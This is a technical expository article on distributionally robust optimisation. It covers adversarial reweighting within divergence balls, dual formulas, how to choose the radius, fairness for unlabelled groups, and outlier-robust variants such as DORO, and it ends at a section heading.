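# Distributional robustness and the adversarial reweighting of training and evaluation samples

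## Sample weights, divergence balls and the worst case

Distributional robustness concerns how much a result computed from a sample can change when the population behind the sample changes. The result may be a model fitted to training data, or a number computed from a test set or survey, such as an error rate or the estimated effect of a loan programme. Most such results come from averages, which depend on how much weight each data point gets. In adversarial reweighting, the analyst works out the worst result an opponent could produce by changing these weights within a stated limit. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) picks the model whose worst result is least bad.

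### Losses and weights

A loss is a number that scores one prediction on one item, and is higher for worse predictions. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so its average over a sample is the error rate. Other losses, such as the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, measure how wrong a prediction is. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average loss on the sample, weighting every item equally.

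Counting every item the same is a choice, though an easy one to miss. The general form of an average over n items is

(w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / n

where ℓᵢ is the loss on item i and wᵢ is its sample weight. Weights cannot be negative and must average 1. A weight of 1 is a point's ordinary share, a weight of 2 makes it count double, and a weight of 0 removes it.

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 of its own patients, 200 of them over 75. A second hospital wants to use the model, and 40% of its patients are over 75. This difference between the two populations is a distribution shift. To estimate the model's error rate at the second hospital from the first hospital's records, one gives each older patient weight 2 (40% divided by 20%) and each younger patient weight 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). Sample weights that represent a shift are always ratios of the new share to the old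 share. The estimate assumes that patients within each age group are alike at the two hospitals.

An analyst who has the second hospital's age figures does not need an adversary. The adversary is useful when the analyst has some idea how large the shift may be but does not know which patients it will make more common.

### Measuring the size of a reweighting

To limit the adversary one needs a distance between the new weights and the original ones, which all equal 1. An f-divergence is such a distance. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to each weight, and average the results over the sample:

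D = (f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)) / n

Because f is convex and the weights average 1, D is never negative. Choosing f(w) = w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Choosing f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

The discussion below uses one example, in which a model errs on 2 of 10 items, an error rate of 20%. Doubling the weight of the two errors and reducing the weight of the other eight items to 0.75 raises the error rate to 4/10, or 40%. The weights still average 1, since two 2s and eight 0.75s sum to 10. For the KL divergence from uniform weights, each error contributes 2 log 2 = 1.386 and each correct item contributes 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.216, which average 0.105 nats over the ten items. For the chi-squared divergence, each error contributes 1 and each correct item 0.0625, for an average of 0.25. The simplest measure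 is the largest weight, which here is 2.

The same arithmetic gives the price of pushing the error rate higher.

| Error rate after reweighting | Weight on each error | Weight on each correct item | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.75 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.25 | 0.832 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 1.609 | 4.00 |

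For small reweightings, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence, and it grows faster for larger ones. Conventions differ between papers, which complicates comparisons of radii. In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) put a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared divergence, so a reweighting with a divergence of 0.25 here has a divergence of 0.125 there. The KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. The reverse version averages −log w and is infinite if any weight is zero.

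A divergence ball is the set of all reweightings whose divergence from the original sample is at most a chosen radius, written ρ. A KL ball of radius 0.105 around the ten items contains the weights above and every other reweighting with a divergence of at most 0.105, whichever items it upweights. No reweighting in the ball can give weight to an item that the sample lacks. If the second hospital treats a disease that is absent from the first hospital's records, no set of weights on those records will represent it. For such shifts, researchers use transport balls, which let the adversary move data points.

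### A game between a learner and an adversary

DRO is a game with two moves. The learner picks a model. The adversary looks at the model's losses and picks weights from the ball to make the weighted average as large as possible. The learner, expecting this, picks the model for which that maximum is smallest:

minimise over models (maximise over weights in the ball (average of wᵢℓᵢ))

A radius of zero leaves the adversary only one option, all weights equal to 1, and the problem is ERM again.

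The game between learner and adversary can change which model is selected. Model A has loss 1 on two of the ten items and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.20. Model B has loss 0.25 on every item. ERM selects A, which has the lower average. But with a chi-squared radius of 0.25, the adversary can raise A's average to 0.40, while B's stays at 0.25 under any weights because its losses are all equal. DRO therefore selects B, although B's average loss is 0.05 higher than A's if no shift happens. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the radius, and DRO switches from A to B at a chi-squared radius of only about 0.016.

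*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the idea of optimizing against a worst-case distribution to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on the newsvendor problem, in which a trader must order stock before seeing demand. Scarf assumed that the trader knew only the mean and variance of demand, and let the adversary choose any distribution with those two moments. Later work mostly used similar sets. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always include implausible ones that a decent record of past demand would exclude. In 2013 Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues proposed using a ball around the observed data instead, with an f-divergence as the distance. The ball's radius is adjustable, and one can shrink it as more data become available.

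The survey also places DRO between stochastic programming and robust optimisation. Stochastic programming assumes a known probability distribution and optimises the average outcome under it. Robust optimisation, which goes back to Soyster in 1973, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome, so it can be too cautious for practical use. DRO optimises the average outcome under the worst distribution that an adversary can choose from a set.

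DRO is also easily confused with a third related area, the outlier-resistant statistical methods for which Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many of these estimators correspond to the optimistic version of DRO, which optimises for the best distribution in the ball. The difference matters when items are mislabelled, because such items usually have a high loss. Huber's methods reduce their influence, whereas a DRO adversary increases their weight.

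### From n weights to one number

The adversary chooses a weight for every item, so a sample of a million items has a million weights, jointly constrained by the budget ρ. For the common balls, the search over weights reduces to a search over a single number, which makes DRO usable.

The limit ρ on divergence can be replaced with a penalty. The adversary may then choose any reweighting, but its objective falls by a nonnegative amount λ for each unit of divergence above ρ and rises by λ for each unit below. Every reweighting inside the ball is still available and scores at least as high as before, so for any λ the maximum of the new objective is an upper bound on the worst case in the ball. How tight the bound is depends on λ, and because the problem is convex, the tightest bound equals the worst case exactly under mild conditions. Finding the λ that gives the tightest bound is called the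 dual problem.

The gain is that items stop competing for a shared budget. Under a price, the best weight for an item depends only on its own loss, on λ, and on one further number η that keeps the weights averaging 1. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, state the general result, which they credit to Ben-Tal and co-authors. Writing E for the ordinary equally weighted average over the sample, the worst case over the ball is the smallest value, over λ ≥ 0 and any η, of

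η + λρ + E[λ g((ℓ − η)/λ)]

Here g is the convex conjugate of f, meaning that g(t) is the largest value of tw − f(w) over all weights w. The problem then has two unknowns, whatever the sample size. For each of the three balls below, we can eliminate one of them by hand.

#### The KL ball: exponential tilting

For the KL divergence (with f written as w log w − w + 1, which changes nothing when weights average 1) the conjugate is g(t) = exp(t) − 1. Setting the derivative in η to zero gives η = λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], and substituting it back leaves

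worst case = smallest value over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]

The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), where ℓ is an item's loss. Under this exponential tilting, each extra unit of loss multiplies an item's weight by the same factor. A smaller λ makes the tilt steeper, and the correct λ is the one at which the divergence of the tilted weights equals the ball's radius.

A formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues derive, gives a short proof that no reweighting in the ball has a higher average loss. For any bounded function h of the data, the KL divergence of a reweighting is at least the reweighted average of h minus log E[exp(h)]. Setting h = ℓ/λ and multiplying by λ > 0 shows that the reweighted average loss is at most λ times the divergence plus λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]. The divergence is at most ρ inside the ball, so the reweighted average loss there is at most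 λρ + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)].

In the ten-item example with ρ = 0.105, the bound is 0.464 at λ = 0.5 and 0.453 at λ = 2. The lowest bound is at λ = 1.02, where the two terms are 0.107 and 0.293 and sum to 0.40. The tilt at that λ multiplies the weight of an error by exp(1/1.02) = 2.67 relative to a correct item, which matches the ratio of the table's weights, 2 to 0.75. The table's reweighting therefore gives the highest weighted error of any reweighting within the divergence limit ρ.

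The formula contains an average of exponentials, which can be infinite at every λ if the population's losses have a heavy tail. The worst case is then infinite too, however small the radius. A finite sample hides this problem because its average is always finite, but a few very large losses will dominate that average.

#### The chi-squared ball: mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

For the chi-squared ball one can skip the dual at first. The rise in the average loss that a reweighting causes equals the average of (w − 1)(ℓ − m), where m is the ordinary mean loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)² times the variance of the loss. The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence, which the ball caps at ρ. Hence

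worst case = m + √(ρ × variance)

with equality when the weights rise in a straight line with the loss: wᵢ = 1 + √(ρ/variance) × (ℓᵢ − m). In the example m is 0.2 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so with ρ = 0.25 the worst case is 0.2 + √0.04 = 0.40. The weights come out at 2 and 0.75 again.

Duchi and Namkoong point out that for a large enough radius, the straight line drops below zero at the items with the smallest losses, but weights cannot be negative. In the ten-item example, the line reaches zero only at ρ = 4, when the error rate has already hit 100%. With graded losses, it can reach zero much earlier. Suppose one of ten items has loss 0, eight have loss 1 and one has loss 2, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.2. The easiest item's weight is already zero at a radius of 0.2. At a radius of 1, the formula gives 1.447, while the true worst case is 1.392. For losses confined to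 an interval of length M, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the formula never understates the worst case and overstates it by at most M times the radius.

When some weights do hit zero, the dual takes over. The conjugate for the chi-squared divergence contains a term that switches off at low losses, and solving out λ leaves a search over one threshold:

worst case = smallest value over η of η + √(1 + ρ) × √E[(ℓ − η)₊²]

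where (ℓ − η)₊ means the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. Items below the threshold get no weight, and above it the weight grows in proportion to the excess. The ten-item case has its minimum at η = −0.6, below every loss, so no item drops out and the value is 0.40 as before.

#### A cap on the weights: conditional value at risk

The third adversary can choose any nonnegative weights that total n, as long as none exceeds 1/α, for some fraction α between 0 and 1. Its best reply is greedy. It gives the maximum weight to the item with the highest loss, then to the next highest, until the weights total n. A fraction α of the sample then has weight 1/α, and the rest has weight 0. The worst case is therefore the unweighted average loss over the fraction α of the data with the highest losses, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

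The dual comes from the same general formula. Let f be 0 for weights up to 1/α and infinite above, so that the conjugate is g(t) = t/α for positive t and 0 otherwise. The price λ cancels and the threshold remains:

CVaR = smallest value over η of η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α

The adversary needs to know only where the worst fraction begins. At the best threshold η, the items above it get full weight, and the formula adds their excess, averaged over the worst fraction, to η. With α = 1/2 and two errors in ten items, the worst half consists of both errors and any three correct items, so its average loss is 2/5 = 0.40. In the dual, η = 0 gives the same value, 0 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.40, and any other η gives more.

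All three adversaries reach 40% on this example because the loss takes only two values, which leaves little room for their results to differ. They do differ on the graded losses above. To raise the average from 1 to 1.2, the adversaries for chi-squared and for capped weights can both give weight 0 to the easiest item, 1 to the middle eight and 2 to the hardest. The weights that do this with the smallest KL divergence are about 0.35, 0.91 and 2.35. They come from exponential tilting, which never removes a point completely and puts more weight on the highest losses.

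One kind of ball can contain another and still be much larger. Any reweighting with a cap of 2 has a KL divergence of at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, so a KL ball of that radius contains every reweighting available to the capped adversary. It also contains many others, and its worst case on the ten items is about 75%, compared with 40% under the cap. Swapping one ball for a supposedly equivalent one can therefore produce a very different adversary.

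### What the radius is for

Two quite different worries lead people to draw a divergence ball, and they call for radii of very different sizes.

One worry is sampling noise, since another sample from the same population would have given a different error rate. More data reduces this uncertainty, so the radius should shrink as n grows, and Duchi and colleagues prove that the right rate is 1/n. For independent data, the averages reachable by reweighting the sample within a ball of radius ρ/n form a confidence interval for the true average. Its coverage tends to the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom is at most ρ. An analyst who wants only an upper limit with 95% confidence sets ρ = 2.706, the 90% point of that distribution, because in half of the remaining 10% of cases the true average falls below the interval and the upper limit still holds.

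With n = 1,000 and an error rate of 20%, the radius is 0.0027 and the worst case is 0.2 + √(0.002706 × 0.16) = 22.1%. This is the ordinary one-sided 95% confidence limit, 0.2 plus 1.645 standard errors. The adversary reaches it by giving each error a weight of 1.104 and each correct answer a weight of 0.974. The choice of divergence hardly matters when the ball is this small. A KL ball with half the radius, 1.353/n, gives nearly the same worst case, and Duchi and colleagues show that every smooth f-divergence does so once f has the right curvature at 1.

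Their theorem applies to the error rate of a single model. It also applies to the lowest average loss that any model in a family could achieve on the population, as long as one model is uniquely best. The data points must be independent. If they come in a dependent sequence, as successive readings from one patient do, the interval has the wrong coverage and needs a correction.

Training against a shrinking ball amounts to penalising variance. The learner minimises the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so it favours a model with even losses over one with a slightly lower average but erratic losses. Minimising that sum directly is difficult because the standard deviation is generally not convex in the model's parameters, even for simple losses, and a search can get stuck. When the loss is convex, the worst case over a ball is a maximum of convex functions and therefore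 also convex. Duchi and Namkoong build their method on this convexity. They show that the resulting model's true loss is, with high probability, within a term of order 1/n of the best available trade-off between loss and standard deviation. They also construct a case where the method's excess loss falls like (log n)/n, while that of ERM falls only like 1/√n. In classical problems where ERM is already efficient, however, they note that the robust version introduces a bias of order √(ρ/n) without any benefit.

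The other worry is a real shift, such as the second hospital's older patients. Collecting more data from the first hospital doesn't reduce this shift, so the radius has to stay fixed as n grows. Under a fixed chi-squared radius of 0.25, a 20% error rate has a worst case of 40%, whether there are a thousand items or a million. Under the sampling radius of 2.706/n, the worst case with a million items is 20.07%.

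The two radii are easy to mix up because they nearly coincide on small samples. With the ten items of the running example, the sampling radius is 2.706/10, or about 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 that doubles the error rate. A reader who saw only this example could not tell whether the 40% guards against an unlucky draw or a changed population (and with n that small the confidence limit is a rough approximation). At n = 1,000, a radius of 0.25 is over ninety times the sampling radius, so a fixed radius is far more cautious than necessary if it only has to protect against noise. Kuhn and colleagues report that, for balls in the reverse KL divergence, a constant radius r corresponds to a confidence limit whose chance of failure shrinks like exp(−rn), which for r = 0.1 and n = 1,000 is exp(−100).

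Sampling theory can therefore supply the shrinking radius, but the fixed one has to come from knowledge of the shift. The weight cap is the easiest constraint to interpret. Any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the data corresponds to weights no larger than 1/α, so the CVaR at α bounds the average loss on every such subgroup, including those no one has identified. An analyst who fears that the eventual users will resemble some unknown half of the sample can set α = 1/2. A radius in nats is harder to interpret, and the practical way to choose one is to calculate the divergence for a few shifts considered possible and take the largest.

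Even with a well-chosen radius, the worst case tends to be pessimistic, because the adversary can reweight the samples in any way that stays within the ball. If the model errs on 100 of the 200 older patients at the first hospital and on 100 of the 800 younger ones, its overall error rate is 20%. The shift to the second hospital has a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 and raises the error rate to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 27.5%. The worst case in the ball of radius 0.25 is 40%, because the adversary can put all the extra weight on the patients the model got wrong, regardless of age. If the adversary could reweight only by age, the worst case would be 27.5%.

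## Classifiers trained against every reweighting in a divergence ball

A company that runs a speech recogniser may suspect that it transcribes certain accents less accurately. If the company doesn't know which users have those accents, it cannot compute each group's error rate or train on it. Training against every reweighting in a divergence ball can address this without group labels, because a large enough ball contains the reweighting that turns the whole user base into any one of the groups.

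*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) built a training method on this idea. Suppose a group makes up a fraction α of the users. The weights that single it out are 1/α for its members and 0 for everyone else, and their chi-squared divergence is α(1/α − 1)² + (1 − α) = 1/α − 1. If no group is smaller than α, then no group's average loss can exceed the worst-case loss over a ball of that radius. The trainer has to guess the smallest group's share but needs no other information about groups.

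Hashimoto and colleagues use a larger radius, (1/α − 1)², which for a 20% group is 16 instead of 4. For error rates, either radius gives a very loose limit. At a radius of 4, the adversary can raise any error rate of at least 20% to 100%, and at 16 an error rate of 6% is enough. The limit is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss and the groups differ from one another. It is loosest when a group that does well on average contains a few people with very high losses, because DRO then upweights those people instead of the worst-off group.

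Training minimizes the dual form of the chi-squared worst-case loss, which gives no weight to items whose loss is below a threshold. Hashimoto and colleagues tune the threshold as a hyperparameter, so the method needs only a small change to ordinary training code.

### Users who leave

They also studied what happens when a company retrains its model on whoever is still using it. Each round, a group's size becomes its old size times the fraction of members who stay, plus some newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the group's average loss rises.

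In the simplest example, the service outputs a single number. One group wants −1, the other wants +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. Users stay for the next round with probability exp(−loss). If the groups are equally large, ERM outputs 0, everyone has a loss of 1 and the groups stay equal. But if one group becomes slightly larger, the output moves towards the number that group wants, its loss falls and more of its members stay. Each round multiplies a small surplus by 3/e, or about 1.10, so ERM turns a chance imbalance into a lasting one.

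Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the same process with a classifier. Two groups started with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and users stayed with probability equal to the accuracy they experienced. One linear classifier suited both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. In most of ten runs, ERM rapidly lost accuracy on one group after about 300 rounds. DRO, configured for a smallest group of 20% of users, kept accuracy at about 80%. They prove that no group's share falls below α as long as the worst-case loss stays under a threshold that depends on how users react to errors, but say this condition is hard to verify in practice.

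For their experiment with people, Hashimoto and colleagues built text autocomplete systems from simple next-word models. They trained the models on 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had classified as African-American English or Standard American English. They mixed the two dialects in five proportions and trained one model with ERM and one with DRO on each mixture, which gave ten systems. They recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets with the system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time, because a real online experiment would have cost too much. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight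 decrease for the majority dialect.

These numbers are encouraging, but nobody in the study actually left a service, and the workers copied assigned tweets instead of writing in their own dialect. Judging by their comments, the workers also seemed to value completions of slang more than those of common words, so some of the gain may have come from something the loss did not measure.

### Worst-case error and ordinary error rank models alike

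At the same conference, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raised a serious objection. They prove that ranking classifiers by their worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rate.

Take a classifier with error rate p. Every item has loss 1 or 0, and the adversary gains nothing by treating two errors differently. If it has given them weights of 3 and 1, it can give both a weight of 2 instead. The weighted error stays the same, and because f is convex the divergence cannot rise. The same goes for correct items. The adversary's choice therefore comes down to one weight r₁ for all errors and one weight r₀ for all correct items, with

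p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀ = 1

The worst-case error is p r₁ at the largest r₁ that the radius allows. Two models with the same p have the same worst-case error, even if one makes all its errors on a single group of people.

The last step is to show that the worst case rises with the error rate p. Under a KL radius of 0.105, a model with 10% errors has a worst case of about 26%, with a weight of 2.6 on each error and 0.82 on each correct item. To bring a model with 20% errors to the same 26%, the adversary needs weights of only 1.3 and 0.925. These are closer to 1 and give a divergence of 0.011 nats, about a tenth of the radius. Using the rest of the radius, the adversary can raise the second model's error to 40%. A model with 30% errors reaches about 52%. The general proof follows the same steps for any f-divergence, because matching the better model's worst case always leaves part of the radius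 unused. The only exception is a radius so large that the adversary reaches 100% error on both models, in which case they tie.

So tuning a model by its worst-case error rate on validation data leads to the same settings as tuning it by the ordinary error rate. The earlier ten-item example, in which DRO preferred model B to model A, depended on B having a loss of 0.25 on every item. That reversal cannot happen when every loss is 0 or 1.

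### The classifier that training finds

Training rarely minimises the error rate itself, because the error rate changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient for gradient descent. One common substitute is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the model's score times the true label (+1 or −1) and is negative when the model is wrong. The ranking theorem does not cover this loss, which takes a continuous range of values rather than only 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for such substitutes.

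The first assumes that the learner knows the training distribution exactly and can choose any function as its model. It also assumes that f is differentiable and that the loss is "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimising it without restrictions produces the most accurate possible classifier. The standard losses have this property. Under these assumptions, DRO predicts the same class as that classifier on every input that the worst-case reweighting gives weight to, and at least one DRO solution does so on every input.

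To see why, suppose that 70% of patients with certain test readings have a disease. The adversary can raise the loss by giving more weight to the healthy 30%, which makes the readings less informative. For the DRO classifier to predict "healthy", the adversary would have to keep adding weight until the healthy patients outweighed the sick ones. But a classifier that predicts "healthy" has higher losses on the sick patients, so the adversary could raise the loss by moving some weight back to them, which would also lower the divergence. A weighting that leads the classifier to predict "healthy" therefore can't be the worst case.

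Hu and colleagues' other theorem does not assume unlimited data or an unrestricted model. It covers any model that gradient descent can train, including neural networks, as long as the output is a single number. At a DRO solution, the adversary's weight on an item is a nondecreasing function of its loss. Multiplying the slope of the loss by that weight gives the slope of another loss, which Hu and colleagues call "steeper". The DRO solution is a stationary point of ERM with this steeper loss, meaning the gradient is zero there. For a linear model with a convex loss, a stationary point is a global optimum.

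For the KL ball, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). If λ = 1 and ℓ is the logistic loss at margin m, exp(ℓ) equals 1 + exp(−m), so DRO on the logistic loss is ERM on the exponential loss. This gives badly misclassified points much more influence on the gradient, because the exponential loss is 148 times as steep at a margin of −5 as at the decision boundary, while the logistic loss is only about twice as steep.

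Under mild conditions the steeper loss is classification-calibrated, so with enough data and a flexible enough model it leads to the same classifier as the original loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good. That seems too strong for restricted models. A linear classifier often cannot fit every group well at once, and a steeper loss can produce a different compromise between them. This is how Hashimoto and colleagues could find a real gain in their simulation, which measured accuracy on one particular group rather than the worst case over the whole ball.

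The objection does not apply to regression, because the user usually cares about the same loss at test time that the learner minimised in training, such as squared error. Reducing the worst-case loss then does improve robustness, though Hu and colleagues warn that a few outliers can dominate the fit.

### An adversary that can reweight only categories

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each item separately. They propose that the user sort the data into categories, such as class labels, subtypes of a disease, or the time and place of collection. The adversary may change how common each category is but must give all items within it the same weight. For a small chi-squared radius ρ, the worst case becomes

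ordinary error + √ρ × (standard deviation of the error rate across categories)

with each category counted in proportion to its size. For the hospital model that errs on half of the older patients and an eighth of the younger ones, the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, and a radius of 0.25 gives 20% + 7.5%, the same 27.5% as before. A second model that errs on 21% of both age groups has a worst case of 21%. The restricted adversary prefers the second model, while the unrestricted one ranks it slightly behind the first, at 41.4% against 40%.

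Their experiments compared ERM, DRO with an unrestricted KL ball of radius 0.5, and DRO restricted to categories, using linear models on eight datasets with 50 random splits of each. With class labels as the categories, unrestricted DRO had a higher average error rate than ERM on all eight datasets. On five of them, its worst-case error rate over class proportions was also higher than ERM's, although one would hope it guards against such shifts. Restricted DRO had the lowest worst-case error rate on seven of the eight. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case error rate was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for unrestricted DRO and 22.5% for restricted DRO, but restricted DRO's ordinary error rate was 19.3%, compared with 14.3% for ERM. Restricted DRO's advantage is partly due to the test using the same categories and radius as the training.

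### Outliers and mislabelled points

The steeper loss may help explain unrestricted DRO's poor results. Suppose 2% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and the model predicts well enough that these items have the highest losses. The tenth of the data with the highest losses then contains every wrong label, so a fifth of it is mislabelled. An adversary that puts equal weight on the items in that tenth and none on the rest trains the model on data ten times as noisy as the original. Hashimoto and colleagues had also recognized this difficulty. They noted that an attacker could create high-loss points that look just like a minority group, and left open whether any method could protect unknown groups while resisting outliers.

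In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records with ERM, CVaR and the chi-squared ball, and measured accuracy for four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply from one pass through the data to the next. They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining 4,049 records, DRO trained stably and performed well.

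This alone is not decisive because, as *Contextures* (2025) points out in an account of the same experiments, high-loss records need not be outliers. Removing them may simply have made the task easier. Zhai and colleagues got better evidence by then randomly flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM's accuracy fell only slightly, while both DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

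Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), discards a small fraction ε of the data before taking the worst case. At each training step it

1. computes the losses on a batch and sorts them,
2. drops the fraction ε with the highest losses,
3. computes the CVaR or chi-squared worst case on the rest, and
4. updates the model to reduce that worst case.

In a batch of 200 with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, CVaR with DORO drops the two highest losses and averages roughly the next twenty. DORO re-sorts the losses at each step, so an item dropped early in training can count again later.

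Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of faces, and on CivilComments, where it was to recognise toxic language in 269,038 online comments. Each dataset had 16 overlapping groups. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
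| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

DORO helped most clearly with CVaR on CelebA, where it recovered most of the average accuracy that plain CVaR had lost and raised worst-group accuracy by nearly six points. It also made training steadier, cutting the standard deviation of average accuracy between passes from 11.5 points to 4.0. The gains elsewhere are smaller, at less than two points on COMPAS. Zhai and colleagues write that DORO improves both average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset, but on CelebA its chi-squared version had a lower average accuracy than plain chi-squared DRO.

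The settings that worked best do not match the theory well. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a guarantee for every group would need α = 0.008. DORO reached its highest worst-group accuracy at α = 0.25, where the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a quarter of the data. In that experiment it discarded 1% of each batch, which is more than the smallest group's share of the data.

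Zhai and colleagues prove an upper bound on every group's average loss under contamination. The bound is the larger of three times the CVaR that DORO computes and (3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ bounds the root-mean-square loss on the clean data. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 3.0σ. Any model already satisfies a bound of σ/√α, or about 3.2σ, so the theorem adds very little at these values.

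### Contaminated data since 2025

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that another problem with DORO is that its theorems describe the model that minimises its objective, but nobody has shown that its algorithm finds that model or comes close to it. They also argue that f-divergence balls are a poor starting point when training data may be corrupt, because those balls amplify extreme points.

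Their own method separates data corruption from distribution shift, two problems that earlier work had often merged. An attacker first replaces a fraction ε of the training data with arbitrary points, and the clean population then shifts before the model is deployed. They use a transport ball to handle the shift, and they handle the corruption by replacing a key average in the training algorithm with an estimate that a small fraction of bad points cannot move far. The resulting model's worst-case loss is within a term of order √ε of the best achievable, and the algorithm is efficient. The proof covers linear predictors with convex losses whose growth rate is capped, so it does not extend to the neural networks in Zhai and colleagues' experiments.

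*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) also replaces the plain average, using a median of means. This method splits the data into blocks, averages the loss in each block and takes the median of those averages, so outliers do little harm unless they spoil about half of the blocks. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reverses the adversary by choosing the weights in the ball that minimize the average loss, on the assumption that high-loss items are probably mislabelled. This is the optimistic version of DRO that Kuhn and colleagues linked to Huber's methods, and it would also take weight away from a badly served minority.

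Wrong labels may not always do this damage, however. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with 10% or 20% of the training labels corrupted at random. A method that gave more weight to high-loss images still did better on clean test sets from other distributions than methods without DRO, and better than a variant that upweighted random images. The paper suggests that losses on mislabelled images fluctuate from one training pass to the next, while losses on images from an underrepresented group stay high. That might hold for random errors, but an annotator who always mislabels the same kind of image would produce consistently high losses too. The experiment did not measure accuracy on minority groups, so it does not directly contradict the COMPAS result. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher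 On-Policy Distillation* (2026), on training one model to imitate several others, still lists sensitivity to outliers as a known weakness of DRO and adds outlier-resistant estimates to reduce it.

### When an unrestricted ball helps

Even with clean labels, reweighting matters only if the model cannot fit every training point. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai and colleagues prove that for linear models with more parameters than data points, and for very wide neural networks, training with almost any reweighting scheme gives nearly the same model as ERM. In linear regression, for example, if all parameters start at zero, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to them, and the weights affect only the proportions. When the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every training point, so weighted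 and unweighted training both converge to it. DRO did change the models on CelebA, possibly because Zhai and colleagues kept the best model from any pass through the data instead of training until the losses vanished.

Reweighting within the ball changes a classifier more when the model is too simple to fit everyone. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) generated two groups, one with 80% of the data and the other with 20%. A linear classifier could separate the classes within either group, but not in both groups at once. They retrained the classifier 30 times while people altered their features in response to it. ERM settled at about 90% accuracy for the majority and 54% for the minority. DRO raised minority accuracy to 66% to 67%, but majority accuracy fell to between 69% and 74%, and overall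 accuracy dropped by 11 to 15 points. Hashimoto and colleagues would defend such a trade by citing John Rawls, who held that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. They still advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people whom the adversary upweights may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

An unrestricted ball is therefore most useful with graded losses, fairly clean labels and a model too simple to fit every group. Someone still has to choose the radius and decide when to stop training, and Zhai and colleagues chose both using validation data with group labels. They also tried selecting models without group labels, for instance by the lowest CVaR on the validation set, but found none of these methods satisfactory.

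## Training for the worst-off group: bird photographs and patient records

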